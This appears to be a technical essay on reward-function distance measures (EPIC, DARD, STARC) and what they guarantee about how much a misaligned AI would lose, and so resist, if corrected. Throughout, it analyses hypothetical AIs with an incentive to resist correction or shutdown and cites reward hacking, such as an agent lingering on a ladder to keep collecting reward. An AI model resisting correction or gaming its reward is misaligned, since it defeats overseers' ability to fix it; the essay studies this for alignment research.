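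The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval under random coverage was a possible sign of a problem. It ran from about 0.003 to 0.035, which is very wide for a mean of 0.017, while the regression reward's interval was only 0.001 wide. A few samples near the mirage probably made a large difference to the result. But under expert coverage, even the top of the interval was below 0.0001, so a narrow interval does not prove that the sample includes everything important.

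Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined a random policy to a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance from the true reward was 0.705, and Mirage's was 0.00003. Choosing the reward with the smaller distance would have meant choosing Mirage, which trains terrible policies.

This is consistent with the theorem. A policy that is best under Mirage goes to the spot that random exploration almost never reaches, so K is enormous and the bound allows a large loss. But a developer can't work out K from the distance alone. They would need to know where the AI would go if it pursued its learned reward freely, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the comparison.

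An AI that had learned Mirage could lose a great deal from being corrected, because it would then go to the goal and give up the extra reward. If the coverage distribution never includes the spot, raising the spot's reward from slightly more than the goal's to a million times more leaves the distance at zero, even though the AI has more to lose with each increase. The booking assistant that missed the sick-child exception has a similar hidden error. Its distance from the intended reward would also be zero if the coverage came only from days when the child is well. In that case the commuter would suffer more than the assistant stood to lose, but the distance doesn't distinguish the two situations.

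Rare states are therefore worth adding to the coverage distribution, particularly states that an AI might seek out once it was free to. Covering everything equally spreads the weight over a vast number of steps and increases K, so it doesn't solve the problem. Gleave and colleagues also got poor results from a distribution in which most steps were physically impossible.

### Using the environment's dynamics

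EPIC depends on the rewards for impossible steps even when its coverage distribution contains none, because canonicalisation draws S and S′ independently. For a household robot, the averages might include a step that starts in the kitchen and ends in the bedroom a fraction of a second later. Such steps never appear in a learned reward function's training data, so the rewards it assigns to them are close to arbitrary.

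Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to avoid this problem. It uses a model of the environment's *dynamics*, meaning which states are likely to follow from each state and action. Its canonicalisation formula is

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

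S′ is now a state that the model predicts after a random action in s, and S″ is one that it predicts after a random action in s′. The potentials still cancel, and DARD then uses the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. The averages for leaving s and s′ include only steps that are possible under the model. The remaining average, over steps from S′ to S″, can still include an impossible step because S″ follows from s′ and may not be reachable from S′, but the two states are usually close together.

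In one of Wulfe and colleagues' tests, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They built a reward that was equivalent to the true one on every possible step but gave random values on impossible steps. Under random coverage, its distance from the true reward was 0.642 by EPIC and 0 by DARD. A learned reward that trained good policies had a distance of 0.690 by EPIC and 0.028 by DARD. When they trained the same kind of model on shuffled data that included impossible steps, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014. This is good evidence that unfamiliar steps caused most of the learned reward's high EPIC distance.

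EPIC also ranked two learned rewards wrongly on a simulated robot arm task. Policies trained on the reward learned by regression scored 82.3, and those trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored 32.8. Under random coverage, EPIC put the comparison reward slightly closer to the true one, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances, 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for comparisons, were close together for such different scores. In the bouncing-balls task, a larger DARD distance of 0.110 went with a drop in performance of only about 10 per cent. The same distance can therefore mean a small loss in one environment and a severe one in another.

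DARD needs an accurate model of the dynamics, although versions with learned models gave similar results in these simple tasks. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD poorly suited to tasks such as PointMaze, where neighbouring steps have almost identical rewards, because noise in the learned reward can obscure the real differences.

DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment. If they do, the rewards an AI assigns to impossible steps don't affect how much reward it can get, and DARD is right to leave those steps out. But an AI that gains new tools or permissions may be able to take steps that were previously impossible. Any errors in its values about those steps would then matter, and DARD would have missed them. EPIC includes such steps in principle, but its result is only as reliable as the learned reward's outputs for steps it was never trained on.

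### When most steps are missing

DARD doesn't help much if researchers have only a small sample of steps with known rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that such small samples are common, either because data is hard to collect or because few steps are possible. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between cells, but an agent that can move only to adjacent cells can take fewer than 400 of them.

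When steps are missing from the sample, the averages in EPIC's formula don't cancel the potentials exactly, so some shaping remains. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrated this with eight states and rewards that were all shaped versions of a constant. Canonicalisation should have given zero in each of 1,000 simulations, and it did when the sample included every step. The standard deviation of the results was 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when about 77 per cent were missing.

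Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), keeps the averages for leaving s and s′ but, like DARD, includes only states that can follow them. It replaces DARD's third average with the average over all steps in the sample, as EPIC does, so that distant parts of the environment still count. This combination would not cancel every potential, so the formula adds four averages that cancel the rest. Most of the averages use the kinds of steps that the sample is likely to contain.

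Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much shaping remains, relative to the size of the rewards, when steps are missing from the sample. The bound for SRRD is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. However, they divide the remaining shaping by a ceiling that rises with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has more terms, so part of its advantage comes from how they define the measure. The proof also assumes that the sample includes nearly all the steps that follow the environment's dynamics.

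The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers took separate samples from two equivalent rewards, so the correct distance was zero. As the samples grew, the SRRD distance approached zero sooner than the DARD or EPIC distance. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the samples never covered more than 10 per cent of conceivable steps, and EPIC did barely better than a comparison without canonicalisation.

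They also used the distances to identify which of several agents a reward function came from, by finding the most similar rewards among labelled examples. They tested this with four kinds of reward in each of seven settings, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and more accurate than DARD in 24. With hand-specified rewards in StarCraft II, for example, its accuracy was 76.5 per cent, compared with 67.4 for EPIC and 69.5 for DARD.

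These tests check whether a distance can identify equivalent rewards or rewards from the same agent. Neither measures how much an agent would lose if another policy replaced its own. SRRD can make better use of the steps in a sample, but it still depends on which steps the sample contains. If none are near the mirage, Mirage and the true reward are identical on every sampled step, and SRRD would give a distance of zero.

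## STARC metrics and bounds on the worst loss

The EPIC theorem limits an AI's stake relative to the typical size of its rewards. But an AI may receive large rewards whatever it does, so the size of its rewards can be a poor measure of how much its choices matter. Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that instead limit the stake relative to the AI's range.

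### Three steps

A STARC metric replaces each reward function with a standard representative, scales both representatives to the same size, and measures the distance between them.

The first step removes potential shaping, as EPIC does, and also removes differences that average out over next states. Suppose a train arrives on time nine days in ten. A reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late then averages 0.9 each time the booking assistant picks that train. Replacing it with a flat reward of 0.9 for picking the train doesn't change any policy's expected return. Skalse and colleagues call such a replacement *S′-redistribution*. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other.

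The easiest way to carry out this step is *value-adjusted levelling*, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is a random next state after action a in state s. V(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onwards under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result is what the AI gains by taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, rather than following that policy from the start. Shaping cancels because it lowers V(s) by the potential of s, and averaging over S′ removes the effect of redistribution.

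For the robot that carries parcels from a depot to a shop, with γ = 0.5, a random policy has a value of 3 from the depot and 1 from the shop under the intended reward. The canonical reward for a delivery is therefore 4 − 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. EPIC also gave 1.5. The two methods agree on the robot's other steps too, because the robot's moves have no random outcomes to average over and a random policy is equally likely to choose either place.

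The second step divides each canonical reward by a *norm*, a measure of its overall size. This could be the L2 norm, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or the range. The third step measures the distance between the resulting rewards, for example by L2 distance or by angle.

Skalse and Abate halve the L2 distance, so the result runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Rewards at an angle of 60 degrees are 0.5 apart, and perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart. The robot's learned reward is 0.36 from the intended one on this scale, the same as its EPIC distance.

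### Rewards as directions

Skalse and colleagues explain these steps geometrically. For any policy, we can list how often it makes each possible transition, giving later transitions less weight because of discounting. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. The lists for all policies form a flat-sided shape, and a reward function is a direction across it. The best policy is at the corner furthest in that direction.

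If the robot starts at the depot, the shape is a triangle. Its corners correspond to waiting at the depot forever, shuttling back and forth, and delivering once then staying at the shop. Shuttling is best under the intended reward, and staying at the shop is best under the learned one. The angle between the two rewards, measured in the plane of the triangle, is about 42 degrees.

A reward function can also have a component perpendicular to the triangle. That component adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change what the robot should do, and canonicalisation removes it. Within a given environment, every STARC distance between two reward functions lies between two fixed multiples of the angle between them after this removal.

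### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance D should have. Both concern how much a move from policy π₁ to policy π₂ can lose under one reward when it loses nothing under the other, so that J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁).

D is *sound* if there is a positive constant U such that, for every pair of reward functions and every such move,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × D(R₁, R₂)

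where range₁ is the range under R₁.

D is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of reward functions, at least one such move has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range₁ × D(R₁, R₂)

and if D is also zero whenever both rewards treat all policies as equally good.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst loss, and completeness means that a large distance rules out a tiny one.

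The STARC paper also proves that sound and complete distances are unique up to *bilipschitz equivalence*, meaning that any two of them, D and D*, stay within fixed multiples of each other. Let W be the worst loss as a share of the range. Because D is complete, L × D ≤ W, and because D* is sound, W ≤ U* × D*. So D is at most U*/L times D*, and the same argument works with D and D* swapped.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. This is true for the kind of guarantee these metrics provide, but the fixed multiples can be large, so two STARC metrics can give quite different numbers for the same pair of rewards and can rank two errors in opposite orders.

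### Where EPIC and DARD fall short

Suppose a courier robot takes either the north or the south road each day, and the traffic light at the end is equally likely to be green or red whichever road it takes. The intended reward is 1 for going north and −1 for going south, plus 100 for a green light or −100 for a red one. The robot can't affect the light, so its expected reward depends only on which road it takes.

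Consider two learned rewards. The first reverses the ranking of the roads but gives the lights the correct values. The second ranks the roads correctly but reverses the values of the lights. With equal weight on all steps, their distances from the intended reward are as follows.

| Learned reward | Preferred road | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads reversed | South | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
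| Lights reversed | North | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0 |

Correcting the first robot would take away its entire range, although its EPIC distance is only 0.01. Raising the value of the lights from 100 to 10,000 lowers that distance to 0.0001 without changing the stake. Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds, because the typical size of the rewards grows as the distance shrinks and their product stays at 1. But the theorem doesn't limit the stake to less than the whole range, however small the distance is.

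Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment, even one with no randomness, where very large rewards for impossible steps can have the same effect as the traffic lights. They argue that range is the right yardstick because the important quantity is how much reward an AI might lose relative to how much it could have had.

The second robot shows that EPIC is not complete, since the robot's EPIC distance is almost 1 even though correction would change nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove this with two reward functions that agree in every possible environment. Suppose only one state has a button, and pressing it is the only way to earn reward. One function gives 1 if the press turns a light green and 0.5 if the light turns red, and the other swaps these values. Whatever the odds of green and red, an AI does best under either function by pressing the button as often as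 it can. The EPIC distance between the two functions is still above zero.

DARD, the variant of EPIC that uses the environment's dynamics, gives the courier the same distances because both roads lead to the same mixture of lights. To prove that DARD is not complete, Skalse and colleagues use an AI that moves through three states in a fixed loop whatever it does. Two rewards are zero on every step of the loop but differ on impossible steps, and their DARD distance is above zero even though no policy is better than any other. The proof needs a coverage distribution that includes impossible steps, but the courier example doesn't. Skalse and colleagues leave open whether a small DARD distance limits regret, but the first courier robot is a counterexample for regret as a share of the range.

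### The bound applied to correction

To apply soundness to correction, we take the learned reward as the one that judges the loss. The AI moves from its present policy to the corrected one, which is at least as good under the intended reward, so

stake ≤ U × range_A × D(R_A, R_H)

where range_A is the AI's range under its learned reward. Unlike the original EPIC theorem, this doesn't require either policy to be the best possible. It covers an AI that pursues its goal clumsily and a correction that only partly works. It doesn't cover a botched repair that leaves the AI worse than before by the intended reward.

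The proof is much like the one for EPIC until the last step, which multiplies by the norm of the canonical reward to convert the loss back into the AI's own units. That norm is at most a constant times the range, because canonicalisation has already removed everything that doesn't affect the range. This bound doesn't hold for EPIC, because its canonical rewards for the courier still include the traffic lights, so their norm can be enormous while the range stays small.

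U depends on the states, the actions, the dynamics and the discount factor, so developers have to work it out for each environment. For the parcel robot, a U of about 4.5 is large enough to cover every pair of rewards. At a distance of 0.36, the theorem then gives an upper bound of about 160 per cent of the range, which is uninformative because no stake can exceed 100 per cent. The true stake is 11 per cent. A distance below about 0.002 would guarantee a stake below 1 per cent. With the EPIC theorem, the same guarantee requires a distance about ten times smaller. Some environments have a much larger U and so require a much smaller distance.

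The AI's stake can also be small when the STARC distance is large, because completeness concerns the worst pair of policies and correction may involve a different pair. In the first drug example, the AI would lose only 1 per cent of its range by switching from the quick, useless drug to the working one, yet the STARC distance between its reward and the intended one is 0.50. The distance is large because the developers are indifferent between approving the useless drug and approving nothing, while the AI would lose everything it values by switching from the useless drug to nothing. Developers who saw only the distance might wrongly conclude that the AI had a strong reason to resist correction, though they would be right to worry about how it would react to being shut down.

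The second drug example has the same distance, and there correction itself takes away the AI's whole range. The stake and the human loss can differ by any factor. But in a given environment, the worst losses under the two rewards, measured as shares of the rewards' ranges, stay within a fixed multiple of each other unless one reward treats all policies as equal. In both drug examples, the worst loss is 100 per cent under either reward.

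Even a guaranteed limit on the stake doesn't settle whether an AI would resist, since that depends on the ratio of the stake to the loss from failed resistance. If that loss is a share q of the AI's range, the theorem limits the ratio to

U × D(R_A, R_H) / q

A small distance therefore guarantees little if q is small too.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on small random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to about five states on average. Independently generated rewards are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they also compared each reward with 16 others spaced evenly along the line to a second reward. This gave 49,152 pairs with a wide spread of distances.

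For each pair of rewards, they found the best policy under each one. They then calculated the loss under each reward, as a share of its range, from using the other reward's best policy, and averaged the two losses. When one reward is the learned one and the other the intended one, this score is the average of the stake and the human loss.

The experiments covered 223 measures, including regret itself. The others combined different ways to canonicalise, scale and compare the rewards. The table shows how strongly some of these distances correlated with regret.

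| Canonicalisation | L2 for scaling and distance | L1 for scaling and distance | L2 distance, no scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.125 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.146 |

The standard versions of EPIC and DARD use L2, so their correlations are 0.778 and 0.782. VAL is the only one of these canonicalisations that produces a true STARC metric, and it did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations. Scaling made an even larger difference, since none of the distances was very useful without it.

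The advantage of STARC over the other distances depends partly on the norm. DARD reached 0.861 with one combination of norms, slightly above VAL with L2. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that doesn't average over next states, so it isn't a STARC metric. Its distance gave more weight to likely steps, which may have had a similar effect to averaging. The scaled versions of VAL ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although by the uniqueness theorem they are all equivalent up to fixed multiples.

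These correlations are good evidence that STARC distances track regret in typical random environments. They are weaker evidence about the stake, because averaging the two losses hides which reward loses more. A pair with losses of 1 and 99 per cent gets the same score as a pair with losses of 50 per cent each. Random environments are also unlikely to include the rare but decisive states that made Mirage dangerous.

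A second experiment used Reacher, a simulation in which a robot arm moves towards a target. The theorems don't strictly apply because the environment is continuous, but developers can still estimate VAL by sampling. They train a network to predict V for a fixed policy and then average over sampled next states, so they don't need an explicit model of the dynamics.

Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four alternatives. They didn't halve the distances, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and perpendicular rewards are about 1.41 apart.

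| Alternative reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version of the true reward | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second, less valuable target added | small | 1.26 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the alternatives correctly, but their sizes are badly wrong. The estimated distance between the true reward and an equivalent one is almost half the maximum, when it should be zero. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimation method adds up absolute errors, which would make every distance too large. However, the estimate for the negative reward is too small. Random errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, because they weaken any correlation between the rewards, which pushes every distance towards 1.41.

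Estimates like these could help developers choose the best of several reward functions, but they can't support a guarantee about the stake. Even for the simple parcel robot, that guarantee required a distance of about 0.002.

### When assumptions are slightly wrong

A STARC distance also depends on the discount factor and the dynamics. Developers who infer an AI's reward from its behaviour (*inverse reinforcement learning*) have to make assumptions about both. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in either assumption, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The result for discounting requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next. Both results cover the standard models of behaviour, including those that assume perfect choices or Boltzmann policies.

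Under Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, though they describe it as nearly perpendicular. The rewards still have something in common at that distance, but it is far too large to guarantee that the worst loss is small.

An example similar to one of theirs shows how this happens with discounting. A traveller with a discount factor of 0.98 can go straight to a destination or pass through a village first. Designers change the rewards by adding 980 for reaching the village and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next leg. At the start of the journey, the later loss is discounted to 980, so the changes cancel and the traveller takes the same route as before.

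An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 values the later loss at 990, so to the observer the changes make the village route worse by 10. Reversing both changes would make it better by 10, again without altering what the traveller does. If the traveller's other reasons for choosing a route are worth less than 10, the two resulting rewards rank the routes in opposite orders at that discount factor, and the distance between them is 1.

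The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, and so must infer the same reward. By the triangle inequality, that reward is at least 0.5 away from one of the two true rewards. The problem remains even if the assumed discount factor is closer to the true one. If the observer assumed 0.9801, amounts a hundred times larger would have the same effect.

Errors about dynamics work similarly. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid on which an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. But if moves always went where the agent intended, the first would reward going right and the second would penalise it.

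Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Under a Boltzmann model, two agents with opposite but very weak preferences both act almost at random, so their policies are nearly identical even though their STARC distance is 1. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, because a reward function can be large overall and still only weakly favour some policies over others.

Suppose developers infer that an AI's learned reward is 0.01 from the intended one. If their assumption about how the AI discounts future rewards is slightly wrong, the true distance could be 0.49 or more, and the bound they calculated on the worst loss would no longer hold.

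These are worst-case results, and some of the examples need very large rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate note that developers might avoid the problem by ruling out such rewards, for instance by assuming the true reward is simple. But developers would then have to be sure they hadn't ruled out the AI's real values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward but that more accurate models reduce them. So better assumptions may help in practice, though they can't provide a guarantee.

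Under a Boltzmann model, an observer who is completely wrong about how often the agent makes mistakes can still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The inferred reward has the wrong scale, but its STARC distance from the true reward is zero.

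## When a small distance still leaves a large stake

The limit that a STARC distance places on the stake includes a constant, U, which depends on the environment. With the same angle between two rewards, an AI can therefore stand to lose almost nothing in one environment and most of its range in another, depending on which outcomes it can reach.

### Smooth trade-offs

Suppose a survey boat has enough fuel to travel up to one kilometre in any direction. The developers want it to end up as far north as possible, but it has learned to value distance 5 degrees east of north. The places it can reach form a disc, and each reward corresponds to a direction across it.

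Left alone, the boat travels 5 degrees east of north and scores 1 km by its own values. A corrected boat goes due north and ends up 87 metres from that point, but by the learned reward it still scores cos 5°, or 0.996 km. The stake is less than 4 metres. Since the boat's worst option scores −1 km, its range is 2 km, and

stake / range = (1 − cos 5°)/2 ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2 per cent. For small angles, the stake shrinks with the square of the angle, so it is about 0.8 per cent of the range at 10 degrees and 0.008 per cent at 1 degree. The human loss is the same size because the disc is symmetrical.

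The stake is tiny because the edge of the disc, near the boat's preferred point, is almost perpendicular to the direction the boat prefers. Many everyday choices work this way. A cook who likes slightly more salt than the diners do would hardly mind cooking to their taste, because food with slightly less salt than the cook's ideal still tastes nearly as good to the cook.

### Treating means as ends

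*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment where a similar angle has a very different effect. It has three states: a common state with an intended reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M, set here to 20. In the first two states, the AI can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, set here to 0.01. Moving on from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and the AI then returns to the common state.

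The paper's hypothetical AI therapist fits this pattern. It treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist an urge, such as the urge to check a lock, for longer and longer periods. The common state would be having no patient, the instrumental goal would be a short, unpleasant exercise, and the terminal goal would be a cure.

Marklund and colleagues score policies by their long-run average reward per step. An AI that always tries to move on spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 over those 102 steps, or 0.186 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1 per step.

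Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 at the instrumental goal. After subtracting each reward's mean, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies, the angle between the two rewards is about 5 degrees. The AI does best by staying at the instrumental goal, where it earns 1 per step. The corrected policy would earn it 21/102, or about 0.206, and its worst option, staying in the common state, would earn 0. The AI's stake is therefore 79 per cent of its range, and people lose their entire range if it stays at the instrumental goal.

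Other values for the learned reward at the instrumental goal give these results.

| Learned reward at the instrumental goal | Angle from intended reward | Stake (share of range) | Human loss (share of range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4° | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2.9° | 1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.7° | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.0° | 79% | 100% |

When the AI changes its policy, the human loss jumps from nothing to everything, while the AI's stake grows from zero. At that point the AI is indifferent between the old policy and the new one, so it has nothing to lose by changing back. This helps the near-miss argument, because an error only just large enough to do harm gives the AI little reason to defend it. But the margin is narrow, since an increase of less than one degree raises the stake from 1 to 60 per cent.

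### The theorem and its assumptions

Marklund and colleagues attribute this kind of error to *conflation*, which means rewarding a state for what it leads to. They measure what a state leads to by its value, V, which is the total reward, above the long-run average, that the best policy collects from that state onwards. In the example, V is 18.6 higher at the instrumental goal than in the common state, although the intended reward is lower there. A learned reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, for some positive c and some constant k,

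c R_A + k = (1 − β) R_H + β V

The learned reward would be correct if β were 0 and would consist entirely of value if β were 1. In the example where the learned reward at the instrumental goal is 1, β is about 0.10.

Their Theorem 1 applies to this three-state environment. It assumes that the learned reward conflates reward and value to at least some degree β* > 0 that doesn't depend on M or ε. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the learned reward earns people −1 per step, the worst possible result.

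The proof assumes ε < β*/3 and M > 9/β*². If β* is 0.1, M must exceed 900, but these conditions are sufficient, not necessary. A more direct test covers M = 20. The learned reward is 0 in the common state, so the AI stays at the instrumental goal whenever its reward there exceeds 20ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.198.

The theorem is about the human loss, but a similar calculation gives the stake. For a fixed β and a very large M, the stake approaches the AI's entire range as ε shrinks, because the corrected policy spends more and more of its time in the common state. This holds for any β above zero, and a smaller β means a smaller angle, so no angle is small enough to guarantee a small stake in every environment.

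An AI might learn such a reward from people's choices. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, imagines a person choosing between short clips of a robot looking for treasure. The person prefers clips in which the robot approaches the treasure, even if it doesn't get there. A standard learning method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, so it assigns reward to the approach itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by what those steps lead to, this method eventually learns V, up to a constant.

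In the three-state example with M at 20, however, V is about 59 degrees from the intended reward, which is not a small distance. Keeping conflation small requires a method that mostly separates means from ends. Marklund and colleagues expect that perfect separation may be too difficult, but concede that their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings.

One example from practice dates from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

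Conflating means with ends could also affect shutdown. If people want an AI to shut down when it finishes a task, steps towards shutdown are valuable as means. An AI that learned to value those steps for their own sake might stay on to keep taking them.

### Distance between outcomes

If the learned reward is scaled to length 1, the stake is at most

(distance between the two outcomes) × sin(angle between the rewards)

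For the boat, the outcomes are 0.087 km apart and sin 5° is 0.087. Multiplying them gives a limit of 0.0076 km, twice the true stake. Both factors shrink with the angle, so the stake shrinks with the square of the angle.

In the three-state environment, an outcome is the share of time spent in each state. The possible outcomes form a triangle that is 1.41 units long and only 0.012 units high, because no policy can spend much time at the terminal goal. The corrected policy is near one end of the triangle and the AI's policy is at the other. Both rewards are almost perpendicular to the long side, so turning the reward slightly can move the best outcome from one end to the other. When this happens, the distance between the outcomes is large however small the turn is.

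Dividing the maximum length of the set of outcomes by its minimum width gives a simple measure of flatness. The stake's share of the range is at most this ratio times the sine of the angle. The ratio is 1 for the disc and about 118 for the triangle, so the triangle's bound is below 100% only when the angle is less than about half a degree.

### Goodhart's law and early stopping

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, training on a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, may at first increase the true reward and then reduce it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this with the same geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Training moves the policy across the set of outcomes in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a side, then along that side. If the angle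 between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both. The true reward might start to fall each time the path turns at a new side, but this is less likely if the angle is small.

Karwowski and colleagues tested pairs of rewards in grids, trees and random environments. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

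They also derive a rule for when to stop. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when, for the next stretch,

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward)

While the gain is above this threshold, every reward within θ of the proxy also improves, but when the gain is below it, at least one gets worse.

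The three-state example is a favorable case for the rule. The proxy is the learned reward, scaled to length 1, and training starts from a policy that acts at random. Training gains 1 unit of proxy return per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.54 on the second. The third stretch, which leads to the instrumental goal, would gain only 0.04. This is below the threshold of 0.087, so training stops at the end of the second stretch, where the policy is best for people.

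The rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses so much because it guards against a fall in every possible true reward within θ, even when the actual one would have kept improving. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but if θ is too small, the rule may offer no protection.

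Early stopping also controls only what training does. If an AI adopts the proxy as its own goal and later becomes able to plan for itself, it could work out in the three-state example that the instrumental goal scores higher on the proxy. It would then again have 79 per cent of its range at stake.

### Rare errors

A reward can be accurate for nearly every option and still mislead an AI that searches for the best one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. A model gives each of the two better answers 49 per cent of the time and the worst answer 2 per cent. The proxy reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks informative, but it scores the rare bad answer highest. Strongly optimising for this reward therefore makes the model give the bad answer more and more often.

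Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate how many answers best-of-N selection must compare to expose such an error. If two reward models differ only in how good their top-scoring fraction δ of answers really is, the average quality of the answers they select differs by at most

(range of quality) × [1 − (1 − δ)^N]

When δ is 1 per cent, this limit is 1 per cent of the range for N = 1, 47 per cent for N = 64 and 95 per cent for N = 300. Developers who test only with small searches would therefore have little chance of seeing an error that dominates large ones. Similarly, the error in Mirage, the reward designed to fool EPIC, lay in a place that random exploration seldom reached.

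The same concentration can make a reward easy to repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) notes that a proxy reward can produce very poor policies even when correcting it for a few steps would restore the best one. The paper's method asks people to compare the AI's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and mainly lowers rewards that were too high. But even when an error is easy for developers to repair, an AI may have a great deal to lose by giving it up.

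### Heavy tails

When an answer gets an extremely high score, either the answer is very good or the error is very large. Which is more likely depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Gui and colleagues work out how the true quality of the chosen answer changes as N grows, assuming quality has an upper limit.

| Errors in the score | True quality as N grows |
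|---|---|
| Gaussian, independent of quality | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, independent of quality | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Eventually returns to the average |
| Gaussian, but largest for bad answers | Can fall below the average |

If errors follow a Gaussian distribution, each increase in the size of an error makes it rarer by a larger factor, so a very high score is good evidence of quality. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, a huge error is only slightly rarer than one a little smaller, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it is harmful, and they also find that which one applies depends on the tail.

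Heavy tails also weaken behavioural measures. Developers often train a language model with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep it where the reward is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the original policy. If the heavy tail comes entirely from errors in the reward, these policies are no more useful than the original.

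For example, suppose that for every t above 1, a random answer from the original policy has a reward above t with probability 1/t². The average reward is then 2. A new policy that gives an answer with a reward above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the original, has an average reward of about 22. Its KL divergence from the original is below 0.0002. An AI that valued this reward would lose about 90 per cent of its return by going back to the original policy, although almost no test would detect the change. When two policies behave almost identically, the difference in their average rewards can be at most a small share of the gap between the best and worst possible rewards for a single answer, but here that gap has no limit.

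Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Both looked light-tailed, one on random text and the other on text written by a language model, though the second model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that the second model overrated and found none that would give a large reward for a small divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light tails assumes that errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true in practice.

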